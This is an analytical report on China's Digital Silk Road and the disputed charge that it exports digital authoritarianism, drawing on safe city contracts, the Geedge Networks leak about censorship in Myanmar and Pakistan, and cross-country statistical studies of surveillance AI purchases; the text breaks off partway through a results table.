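# The Digital Silk Road and the debate over Chinese exports of AI and surveillance technology

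## What the Digital Silk Road is and what its critics claim

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme under which China has financed and built infrastructure abroad since 2013. President Xi Jinping proposed the initiative that autumn, on visits to Kazakhstan and Indonesia, as a set of land and sea routes joining Asia, Europe and Africa. It began with roads, railways and ports. The Digital Silk Road covers telecoms networks, undersea cables, data centres, smart-city systems and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

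Most of the controversy concerns surveillance. Critics say China exports digital authoritarianism, meaning a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or repress its population. Chinese officials describe these technology sales as development cooperation.

### A label without a list

Two official texts set out the idea. On 28 March 2015 three Chinese ministries, including the National Development and Reform Commission, published *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt*, the plan for the whole Belt and Road Initiative. One paragraph, in a passage otherwise about roads, ports and pipelines, proposed to lay cross-border and undersea optical cables, improve satellite links and "create an Information Silk Road". The paragraph does not mention cameras or AI.

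Chinese officials were already using the name "Digital Silk Road" in 2015. Xi (2017) set out a wider ambition in *Work Together to Build the Silk Road Economic Belt*, the speech that opened the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 14 May 2017. He called for cooperation on artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and for big data, cloud computing and smart cities to become "a digital silk road of the 21st century". He also said that China had no intention to "export our own social system and model of development", though critics now accuse it of doing more or less that.

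Neither text came with a list of projects, and nobody has agreed on one since. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls the label amorphous. Companies have used the label when it helped them. In 2017 Huawei advertised a cable between Finland and Germany as a "direct Digital Silk Road". According to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), Tencent and Alibaba presented investments in Southeast Asia as part of the scheme, although these largely matched plans they already had. The label became a liability once the United States began urging other countries to avoid Chinese equipment, and companies mostly stopped using it but kept selling their products.

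The number of participating countries depends on how participation is defined. Chilukuri and Scanlon count 16 governments that have signed a memorandum on the Digital Silk Road (Thibaut counts 17), compared with at least 146 for the Belt and Road as a whole. But Chinese technology and telecoms firms have projects or investments in at least 165 countries, including the United Kingdom.

The amount of money involved is also unclear. Thibaut collects estimates that include $17 billion for projects completed between 2013 and 2019, more than $74 billion in commitments and finance by 2021, and $200 billion in pledges by 2018. These figures measure different things, and some sources also mix state loans with ordinary company investment. Spending on AI is even harder to estimate because AI is usually part of a larger smart-city or telecoms contract. Thibaut thinks a broad definition would bring the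 total into the hundreds of billions, but presents this as an inference from figures that do not form one consistent account.

### How a safe city sale works

A safe city system combines cameras, networks, analysis software and a command centre for a police force or city government. Huawei uses the name for its own product, but it has become a general term. One of the best-documented sales was to Mauritius, an island state in the Indian Ocean. The main record of the sale is *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*, by AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese lending.

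A sale needs a government body that wants the system. In Ghana this was the Ministry of National Security. According to Graphic Online's *10,000 CCTV cameras to be installed in regional, district capitals*, its minister told parliament that the cameras would make the security and intelligence agencies more effective. In Mauritius, Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015, and the contracts followed in December 2017. Under them, Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned phone company, was to obtain the system from Huawei and lease it to the police for twenty years.

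In April 2018 the Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank), a state bank that promotes Chinese exports, lent Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million at 2 percent interest over twenty years, with no repayments for the first seven. The government of Mauritius guaranteed the loan. It was a preferential buyer's credit, a low-interest loan to a foreign customer for a purchase from a Chinese supplier. Chilukuri and Scanlon note that Eximbank typically requires the borrower to buy at least half of the goods from Chinese vendors, so borrowing from Eximbank largely determines which equipment the borrower buys.

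Two reports from the Parliament of Ghana show how closely a loan can match a contract. The *Report of the Committee on Defence and Interior on the commercial agreement* puts the price of the contract with Huawei and a Chinese state-owned engineering company at $234.6 million. The *Report of the Finance Committee on the preferential buyer credit loan agreement* puts the Eximbank loan at $199.4 million, almost exactly 85 percent of that price.

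The projects combine ordinary and new equipment. The Mauritian plan included 4,000 "smart" cameras along roads and walkways, as well as radios and 4,500 smartphones for the police. Cameras also need a network. The project in Abidjan, the largest city of Côte d'Ivoire, included 270 kilometres of optical fibre for 1,000 cameras, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $57.1 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1*. The network carries the video to servers, where software searches it for number plates, faces or unusual movement. The results go to a command centre, where officers watch screens and send out patrols.

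Surveillance systems take longer to build than contracted, so counting signed contracts overstates how many systems are working. Mauritius opened its command centre in August 2019, two months after the whole system was due. In January 2021, smart cameras were in place at only 756 of 2,000 sites, and one of seven local command centres was working.

The vendor stays involved after installing the cameras. Kasenally, writing for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, says Huawei's offer includes support to "set up, operate and manage these systems". Training and maintenance are a large part of the appeal, since a small police force may have nobody who can run the software, but they also make the buyer dependent on the vendor. Thibaut argues that each layer of technology bought from a Chinese vendor makes it more convenient to buy the next from China and more expensive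 to switch suppliers.

The Mauritian police agreed to lease payments of $465.3 million before tax, more than six times the Eximbank loan. When the national auditor asked for the leases, the police refused to hand them over, citing their confidentiality clauses, and the auditor questioned whether such clauses were constitutional. It was also unclear who held the recordings. The government said the police had custody of them, police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did, and the company said they were stored in a government data centre.

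Other sales differed from this pattern. Tajikistan expected to repay its Eximbank loans with traffic fines from the cameras, AidData reports. In Zambia, ZTE was the vendor and the home affairs ministry was the customer; the minister cancelled the $210 million tender in 2013 after a public outcry and allegations of corruption, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*.

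AidData tracks state finance, so its records best describe sales backed by Chinese state loans. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite an estimate that only about a tenth of Digital Silk Road projects between 2015 and 2022 received direct state-backed loans. A city that buys cameras from a local dealer out of its own budget leaves far fewer records.

### What the technology lets a government do

Facial recognition software turns the features of a face into a string of numbers, called a "faceprint", and measures how close it is to other faceprints. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, distinguish two uses. One-to-one matching checks that a person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. One-to-many matching, the use that changes policing, compares an unknown face with a whole database. Police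 can use a watchlist and live cameras to receive an alert when a wanted person walks past. They can also use stored video and a national set of identity-card photographs to identify people who attended a demonstration last week.

How well facial recognition works depends on the light, the camera angle, the database and how close a match the operator demands. If a system wrongly matched one passer-by in a thousand, a station with 100,000 daily passengers would produce about 100 false alerts a day. Vendors also sell facial analysis, which estimates emotion, age or ethnicity from an image. Critics consider it fundamentally inaccurate.

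Deep packet inspection examines the contents of internet traffic. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with an address and contents. An ordinary router needs only the address, but inspection equipment also compares the contents with known patterns. A telecoms operator installs this equipment inside its network or at the country's international gateway. Encryption hides the text of a message but often leaves the website's name visible, and the size and timing of packets can show which app is in use. The operator can then log the connection, slow it until a video will not load, or block it. A government with this equipment can cut off one messaging service while leaving banks online, or look for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around its blocks.

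Facial recognition and packet inspection are dual-use technologies that serve ordinary public purposes as well as repression. Police use facial recognition to look for missing children, and network engineers use packet inspection to stop malicious software.

### The vendors and the state

Four companies come up repeatedly in the dispute. Huawei and ZTE are telecoms manufacturers that build whole systems, from the network to the command centre. Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest surveillance companies, are best known for cameras, though Dahua has also built complete platforms.

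The companies' ties to the Chinese state differ. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon's ownership table, Huawei is a private company owned by its employees. State-owned shareholders hold a controlling stake in ZTE, and a central state-owned enterprise controls Hikvision. The state owns 12 percent of Dahua.

A company's ownership does not reliably show how much state support it receives, however. Chinese banks lent $14.8 billion for 99 Huawei projects abroad between 1997 and 2019, and Eximbank financed 56 of them. Huawei also reportedly received $75 billion in various forms of government support between 2008 and 2018, which helped it underbid Western rivals.

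Even so, Chinese technology firms are not a single actor. They compete with one another for the same foreign customers, Thibaut observes, and many planned to expand abroad before the Digital Silk Road had a name. Chilukuri and Scanlon, who want Washington to do much more against Chinese technology, still conclude that Beijing controls the firms' foreign business less than outsiders have often assumed. They call the arrangement "state enabled" rather than "state directed".

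### The charge, and the five claims inside it

Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates countries' political freedom, did much to publicise the charge with its 2018 report on internet freedom, subtitled *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*. In 2020 the Democratic staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee published its own report, *The New Big Brother*. Washington think tanks have since developed the argument, often with reservations. Chilukuri and Scanlon write that Chinese products support repressive government around the world, but also that the political effect "ultimately hinges on how those technologies are used and governed".

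Doubters start from that concession. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepts that some of the concern comes from real abuses of Chinese-built systems, but finds that some of it rests on assumptions and ambiguities. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), which deals mainly with Kenya, objects to the picture of Africans as passive recipients and stresses how actively local officials sought the systems out. (DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, itself a Washington think tank, so the dispute does not simply set Washington against everyone else.)

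Much of the argument misses the point because "exporting digital authoritarianism" combines several claims that could be true or false separately. This report divides them into five below, and the division comes from neither side. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

1. China is the leading supplier of surveillance technology. Counts of countries and contracts can test this, provided that they include the competition: Peterson and Hoffman consider China arguably the leading exporter of complete AI surveillance systems, but also name American, Israeli, Japanese, Russian and European producers.

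2. Repressive governments buy disproportionately from China. A list of autocratic customers proves little here, since China trades with nearly everybody. The test is whether autocracies buy more than democracies of similar wealth, and whether they favour Chinese vendors over others.

3. The purchases increase repression. This is the hardest to show, because a government that is already planning a crackdown has good reason to go shopping for cameras. Researchers need to know what the same government would have done without them. The law matters as well: French rules against live facial recognition kept the city of Valenciennes from using all the features of the cameras that Huawei gave it.

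4. Beijing intends to spread its own model of rule. Sales figures cannot settle a question of motive. A country with too many factories would also push exports, and in 2015 China's optical-fibre industry had more than 50 percent overcapacity. Better evidence would be internal instructions, the content of training for foreign officials, or sales that made political sense and no commercial sense.

5. The systems give Beijing data or leverage. Data and leverage need separate proof. For data, investigators would have to find a route by which recordings or messages reach China, or a contract that allows it. Leverage can exist without any such route, if a government owes money to a Chinese state bank and cannot run its police network without a Chinese company's engineers.

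## What documented deployments and leaked files show

The most detailed evidence on exports of Chinese internet controls comes from a leak at one company, Geedge Networks. In September 2025 a group of news outlets and human rights organisations published findings from more than 100,000 of its internal documents, after spending most of a year reading them. The hacktivist group Enlace Hacktivista put the files online on 11 September. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* gives their size as about 600 gigabytes, though one archive of software packages accounts for 500 of those. The rest includes source code, work tickets, network diagrams and engineers' notes to one another.

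Fang Binxing, a computer scientist widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system, co-founded Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist. Much of its research staff came from the MESA lab at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, Fang spoke at an event in Hainan in January 2024 about taking Chinese solutions to the world and named Belt and Road countries as a priority. His remarks are good evidence of the company's aims but weaker evidence of Beijing's. Tong and Cai found no explicit instructions from the Chinese state in the leak.

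Neither Geedge nor China's foreign ministry answered questions about the files. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, have since used the leaked source code to assemble a working copy of the company's main product. They found that it shares quirks with parts of the Great Firewall, such as an unusual way of generating random numbers. The match covers one of the three known systems that give false answers when a user in China looks up a banned site (Risky Bulletin, *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*). Campaigners who call the product a commercial version of the Great Firewall are therefore partly right in a literal sense.

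### What Geedge sold, and to whom

Geedge's Tiangou Secure Gateway is hardware and software for deep packet inspection that a government installs at its telecoms operators. A diagram of one data centre in Yangon, Myanmar, shows an optical device copying the traffic on the operator's fibre. Geedge's machines inspect the copy, and other servers store the records for analysis. Officials at a central office can set blocking rules for every operator at once. A companion program, Cyber Narrator, lets them search the records, for example to find people who use VPNs. Geedge also advertises that the system can decrypt some encrypted traffic, and when it can't, it records who connected to what.

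The files identify four foreign governments as clients and list a fifth, still unidentified, only as "A24". The amount of detail varies widely by client. Kazakhstan was one of the first, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025), but little is publicly known about its system beyond the sale. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region, and the operator Safaricom was among the companies involved. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* reports that researchers who studied the files believe the Ethiopian system served to detect and respond to unrest.

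Myanmar is the best documented of the four. The army seized power there in February 2021. Geedge technicians visited the following year, ran a pilot between June and November 2022, and trained staff of the junta's National Cyber Security Center to block VPNs and control voice calls. By 2024 the system was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecoms companies, up from six companies two years earlier, according to *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar. Wired, reporting on the same files, put the number of simultaneous connections at 81 million. A single phone may hold dozens of connections open, so this figure can exceed the number of internet users in Myanmar, which is about 33 million.

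Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging service Signal. One of the 13 companies, Frontiir, denies having Geedge hardware. Justice For Myanmar rejects the denial, citing a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's data centre.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues examined from outside how far clients used what they bought. They extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tried to reach them from inside several countries. Connections failed for 113,796 of the names in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. These results confirm heavy censorship, especially in Pakistan, but cannot establish that Geedge's machines did the blocking, because a failed connection looks much the same whichever device caused it and the files contain few actual blocklists.

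The evidence is even weaker for the most serious accusation, which is that the system helps the junta find, arrest and kill its opponents. Justice For Myanmar argues that it does, and the location tracking described in the files would make that possible. Tong and Cai, writing three months later, knew of no direct evidence that anyone had used it this way. The junta also has other ways to target opponents. Monitors counted nearly 1,500 arrests for anti-junta content on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram between 2022 and 2024, and police can read public posts without inspecting network traffic. Leaked documents suggest that after the coup, the Norwegian company Telenor handed over traffic data or blocked phones for 1,300 customers on the junta's orders.

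### Pakistan's firewall and its Western parts

Pakistan had a national firewall before Geedge arrived. The telecoms regulator invited bids in 2018 and got a system built on technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Geedge replaced that system in 2023, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), which summarizes a year-long investigation.

Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, amid scrutiny of its work there. The United States put the company on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology, in February 2024. Some accounts of the handover blur these dates. Global Voices links the exit to pressure from US sanctions, but the listing came too late to have caused it. Fear of a similar measure may have contributed. The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the list in October 2024, citing changes to its governance and business practices (Bureau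 of Industry and Security, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). By then the company had left several dozen countries and promised to concentrate on democracies.

The first version of Geedge's system in Pakistan ran partly on equipment that Sandvine had left behind and reused devices from Niagara Networks, an American company, to tap the fibre. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, told The Globe and Mail that it had been unaware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was ordinary off-the-shelf equipment. The French company Thales supplied software that Geedge uses to enforce its licences. According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), the machines will not run without it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) records that Thales confirmed Geedge was a customer, but said that Geedge's product does not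 depend on its software and that it has nothing to do with the surveillance.

By 8 December 2023, the new system was present at four points in Pakistan's network, including a landing station for undersea cables, and held 650,000 web addresses. The country's telecoms regulator runs it. Operators can block VPNs and see which phone and SIM card visited which site.

Pakistan's other big surveillance system, the Lawful Intercept Management System, uses software made by the German company Utimaco and sold by Datafusion, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. It gives the armed forces and the main intelligence agency access to calls, text messages and phone locations, and it can cover more than four million people at once. Amnesty's researchers found from court records that nobody had obtained the warrants that Pakistani law requires. For a Pakistani journalist worried about tapped calls, this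 system is arguably more dangerous than the Chinese one.

### Who can reach the data

The Geedge files are the strongest evidence yet on remote access, but they leave much unresolved. InterSecLab, the digital forensics group that indexed the leak, found in *The Internet Coup* that the system relies on employees in China to manage it remotely, and that students at the MESA lab had access to data about clients' internet users. The foreign government's own staff use a simple interface to choose which VPNs and sites to block, while Geedge maintains the underlying software from China. Geedge also pools the addresses of VPN servers discovered in every country it serves, so a server found in one country can be blocked in another almost at once.

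Sheffey and colleagues came across separate support for the data-sharing claim. The lab's code repository contained large files of website names labelled "E21", the code for Ethiopia. The names seemed to come from taps on a live network, not from a public ranking of popular sites. The files appear to be traffic data from a foreign client, held by a Chinese state laboratory, though they don't show which Ethiopians visited which sites.

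Myanmar's regional sites report to command centres in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, over a private network that Justice For Myanmar thinks is probably cut off from the internet. If so, staff in China could not log in remotely. The support terms offered to the junta provided for Geedge technicians to work in Myanmar, which would make sense for a system that is hard to reach from outside. Technicians on site could still copy data and take it home. The files establish that client data reached a Chinese laboratory in at least one case, but not that Chinese intelligence has a standing feed from every country that bought the gateway.

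The best-known allegation of this kind is older and is supported by less evidence. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. The newspaper relied largely on anonymous sources. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, the head of the union's commission also denied it, and Huawei, which had supplied equipment for the building, denied any involvement. No one has published technical records that would confirm or disprove the report.

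### Uganda and Zambia

Geedge's engineers installed and maintained a censorship system. *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents*, an investigation by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin in the Wall Street Journal in August 2019, accused Huawei employees of helping security officers in Uganda and Zambia spy on particular opponents of the government.

The Ugandan target was Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become an opposition member of parliament. Security officials told the newspaper that intelligence officers had tried for days to get into his encrypted messages and failed. The officers then asked for help from Huawei technicians working with the police, and the technicians used spyware to get into his WhatsApp group. The authorities learned of his plans for street rallies, stopped them, and arrested Wine and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees reportedly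 helped officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and locate the bloggers so they could be arrested. A spokesman for Zambia's ruling party confirmed to the reporters that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei against what he called fake news.

Huawei rejected the allegations completely and said it had never engaged in hacking. Both governments also disputed the story. The reporters had several sources inside the security services but published nothing comparable to the Geedge files, so readers have to weigh officials' accounts against Huawei's denial.

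People who cite the story often leave out the limits the newspaper placed on its findings. It found no evidence that Beijing had spied in either country or had others spy for it. Nor did it find that Huawei's executives in China had known of the technicians' work or approved it, or that anything special about Huawei's equipment had made the spying possible. If the account is right, Huawei supplied skilled people who were willing to help, and banning exports of certain cameras or routers would not stop that. An engineer from another country could in principle do the same work, and European and Israeli companies have sold spyware to governments with records at least as bad.

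### An identity card in Venezuela and a raid in Costa Rica

Venezuela's "fatherland card" enables surveillance through a database rather than cameras or packet inspection. In *How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control*, a Reuters investigation, Berwick (2018) traced the card to 2008, when President Hugo Chávez sent officials to Shenzhen to study China's identity cards. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, introduced the card years later. It is linked to a central database that can include a person's income, property, medical history, state benefits, party membership and whether they voted. Venezuelans came to need the card for subsidised food and other benefits at a time when many could not afford to eat without them.

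ZTE received part of a $70 million budget for the database and a mobile payment system, and its employees worked in a special unit inside Cantv, the state telecoms company. The head of ZTE's Venezuelan business confirmed that the company had sold the servers but said it had no role in how the government collected or used the data. That may well be true, but it would not make the system less useful to Maduro's government. Each record in the database might be harmless in the ministry that first collected it, but combining the records let an official connect a family's food parcel with its turnout at the polls. The card did not record how anyone voted, though voters who depended on the food might understandably have doubted that.

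Costa Rica also depends heavily on Chinese equipment, and its state telecoms company has bought from Huawei since at least the 2000s. Its government also wanted to pool citizens' records. President Carlos Alvarado's office had set up a data analysis unit, and a decree published in February 2020 would have given the unit access to confidential information held by public bodies. After an outcry, Alvarado withdrew the decree within days, and prosecutors raided his offices later that month.

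The comparison is weakened because nobody established that Huawei's equipment had any part in the data unit, so the affair does not show Costa Ricans resisting a Chinese surveillance system. But when Costa Rica's president sought the same kind of power that Maduro had obtained, prosecutors could search his offices, which no Venezuelan prosecutor was in a position to do. Huawei's presence in Costa Rica did not weaken the courts or the press enough to prevent the search.

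### Who asked for the technology

Gagliardone has developed this point about domestic politics the most. He studied African countries where Chinese loans had paid for telecoms networks and found that the loans did not lead them to adopt a Chinese model of the internet. Ethiopia's government used the money to extend a state monopoly that it already wanted. Kenya also took Chinese finance but kept a competitive market and a far more open internet.

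His main studies came before the Geedge leak, and Ethiopia has since bought something much closer to the Chinese model. This weakens any attempt to use his findings to dismiss the whole concern. But the timing fits his explanation at least as well as the rival one. Ethiopia had taken Chinese telecoms loans for well over a decade before Geedge began working there, and Geedge's work began only after a civil war had started.

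A review by the Institute of Development Studies, a research centre in Britain, found no reports of the Chinese state pressing governments to adopt surveillance. Given how many researchers have looked, this is meaningful evidence, but it is weaker than it first seems because a diplomat would be unlikely to press a minister in public. The finding also covers only pressure from the state, and companies do push their products, as Huawei did in Mauritius. In most of the documented cases, though, the buyer was already eager. For example, Geedge's engineers showed Myanmar's officials how to block VPNs according to requirements the officials had drawn up themselves.

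Some systems do much less than their buyers hoped or their critics fear. Pakistan's first firewall was meant to search the web for "immoral" content by keyword. Amnesty's researchers found that it could block sites, but the technology was not good enough for keyword searches. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its safe city system covered, but Kenyan police recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Even Geedge's gateway is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Ablove and colleagues found code patched together from several sources, and one update to the list of recognised apps made a core component restart.

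### How far the cases reach

The Geedge files show which machines stood in which data centre, what they could do and who gave the orders, which contracts and press releases cannot establish. They do not show how typical these sales are. Geedge advertises that more than 40 "global service providers" use its technology but names no countries, so the customer list is incomplete even for this company. Reporters and activists also look where they already suspect abuse. A provincial police force that uses Chinese cameras mostly to watch traffic is unlikely to attract hackers, leakers or investigative reporters, and nobody knows how many such deployments there are for each one like Myanmar's.

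No single case shows what a government would have done with another supplier. Pakistan comes closest, because it used a Canadian system and then a Chinese one. It was already censoring the web with the Canadian system, and the Chinese one gave it better tools for detecting VPNs. According to The Globe and Mail's reading of the files, Geedge gave the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar capabilities they had not had before. If Geedge had turned Pakistan down in 2023, the regulator might have tried to keep Sandvine's old machines running or found a third company to replace them.

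## What counts and cross-country statistics show

Researchers agree that Chinese surveillance technology has reached dozens of countries, but counts for 2018 and 2019 range from 18 countries to more than 100. The lowest count came from Freedom House, which examined only 65 countries, and the highest came from Huawei.

### Counting countries and contracts

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) compiled an index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 of these countries and American companies 32, so at least 20 had suppliers from both. Huawei alone supplied 50, while Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14. Advanced democracies were more likely to have such systems than closed autocracies, at about 51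 percent compared with 37 percent.

A later edition, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (2022), raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. Part of the increase may come from a new category, social media surveillance, which he found in 38 countries. The number of countries with facial recognition rose from 64 to 78, which is probably a better guide to real growth.

Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, counted only Chinese technology and found it in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Feldstein's count for Carnegie was only 63, although his definition was looser. He included countries that had only facial-recognition cameras, whereas she required a platform that combined data from many sources for the police. Much of the gap probably comes from the search itself. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and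 some volunteers, and he left out countries such as Angola, Hungary and Peru because the evidence there was only anecdotal.

Counts can also rise because researchers search better. In 2018 Freedom House found Chinese systems in 18 of 65 countries, and in 2019 Feldstein found them in 47 of the same 65. It is hard to believe that 29 more governments installed them in about a year, though Feldstein read the increase as rapid spread.

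Huawei said in its annual report for 2018 that its safe city systems were in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions. When Greitens asked for a list of the countries, the company declined to give one. She thinks the true number is between Huawei's figure and the lower ones from think tanks, since a vendor has good reason to exaggerate.

Even the higher counts may be too low for cameras. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argues that AI cameras are far more widely available than the 2019 index suggests and that the index underestimates Hikvision. This is plausible because camera sales through dealers leave few records. Huawei's large lead in the index may partly reflect how visible its safe city contracts are.

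None of these totals is a count of working systems. Feldstein recorded whether surveillance AI was present, so a pilot at one railway station counts as much as a national network. He also did not try to separate lawful uses from abuses. Announced projects can run late, as the one in Mauritius did.

### Who buys surveillance AI from China

A country count cannot show whether autocracies favour Chinese suppliers. The April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, uses a list of individual sales instead. The team began with the 1,300 sources behind the Carnegie index. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year from each text, and a research assistant checked whether the text described a deal between countries. Only 313 did, though many of the rest may have been background reading. The team then searched company websites and news coverage,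 and added firms from a commercial database of 2,878 surveillance AI companies.

The dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter by number of deals, with 250 to the United States' 215, but about 85 percent of the deals came from countries other than China. China's lead is clearer in the number of customers. Among the world's 100 largest economies, Chinese companies sold to 83 and American companies to 57. The researchers knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals, so the data don't show which country sold the most by value.

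China's lead in surveillance AI exports might only reflect how much it exports overall. To test this, Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robots, drones and genomics equipment, using 16 categories of customs statistics. They record whether each pair of countries traded at all, and find that the gap between China and other exporters is 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they find no Chinese lead in the other technologies.

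The comparison is uneven, however, because customs officers record even routine shipments, while an AI deal enters the data only if someone mentions it in public. If Chinese companies announce more of their sales than Israeli or French ones do, some of the 47 points reflects publicity. The researchers considered whether American firms keep quiet about sales to autocracies, and their results barely changed when they excluded the United States. This does not test whether firms from other exporting countries keep quiet about such sales.

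The researchers divide countries by their score on Polity, a scale of how democratic a political system is. The 52 autocracies and weak democracies in the sample averaged 8.5 import deals each, of which 2.2 (26 percent) were with Chinese companies. The 48 strong democracies averaged 18.2 deals each, of which 1.6 (9 percent) were with Chinese companies. The less democratic countries therefore made a larger share of their deals with Chinese companies, but still made nearly three quarters of them with companies from other countries.

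These averages seem to contradict one of the paper's main findings, that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but that finding is relative to other frontier technologies. Compared with democracies whose economies are of similar size, these countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely to import other frontier technologies from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, so they were almost as likely as those democracies to import it.

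China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, relative to its exports of other frontier technologies. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 43 points (two standard errors either way). The same calculation for American exports gives −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

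Chinese aid does not explain the preference, nor do the bans that Microsoft, IBM and Google placed on some of their own sales. When Beraja and colleagues used only deals up to 2017, before the first of those bans, China still favoured the less democratic group, though the preference was weaker and the estimate less certain. American exporters favoured democracies.

Greitens, by contrast, found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its use of Chinese platforms. Countries with high crime or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt them. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because in the deals data too, China's customers divide almost equally between strong democracies and everyone else. The tilt away from strong democracies appears only after adjusting for democracies' tendency to have larger economies and buy more technology.

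### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also examined when governments buy, measuring unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. In years when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, depending on the controls. The standard errors are 4.1 to 4.8 points, so the lowest estimate could easily be due to chance and the highest only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

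Other results make these estimates more believable. Imports did not rise before the unrest. There was no such rise in strong democracies, in purchases from the United States or in imports of China's other frontier technologies, although purchases of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern. The researchers take this as evidence that unrest causes governments to buy the technology.

Annual data don't show the order of events within a year, though, and large police systems rarely go from idea to contract in a few months. Mauritius took about two years from Huawei's bid to the signed contracts, so some of the governments may have planned their purchases before the protests began. GDELT's measure of unrest is also very broad, covering demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

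Their evidence on what happens after countries import the technology is weaker. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. The researchers explicitly avoid claiming that the technology caused this. They suggest that a government tightening its control may buy cameras and weaken elections as parts of the same effort. Imports from the United States were associated with a decline of similar size, although that estimate is much less precise. This result fits their explanation better than the idea that Chinese equipment is especially harmful.

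They also report that only 1 of the 21 countries that imported more from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. The difference is large, but it depends on a handful of countries.

### Whether Huawei's projects increased repression

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect on repression. It uses AidData records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It examines four forms of digital repression: internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online content. The scores for these come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that asks experts to rate each country every year.

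Recipients were already poorer, more populous and closer to Beijing than other countries before the transfers, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Carter and Carter instead use the generalized synthetic control method, which estimates what each recipient would have looked like without the transfer. For an autocracy that received its first large transfer in 2010, for example, they first identify the trends shared by autocracies that never received one. They then use the recipient's record before 2010 to work out how closely it followed each trend, and project its score forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projected score and the actual one.

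Their model for country *i* in year *t* is:

Yᵢₜ = βᵢₜTreatedᵢₜ + δXᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the repression score. "Treated" changes from 0 to 1 when the transfer arrives and stays at 1. β is the effect of the transfer. X stands for measured influences such as protests, coups and income, f for the shared trends, λ for how closely the country follows them, and ε for random error. Unlike simpler before-and-after comparisons, this approach does not require repression in recipient and non-recipient countries to have been moving in parallel.

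For transfers of at least $1 million, Carter and Carter obtained these average effects, with standard errors in brackets:

| Form of digital repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

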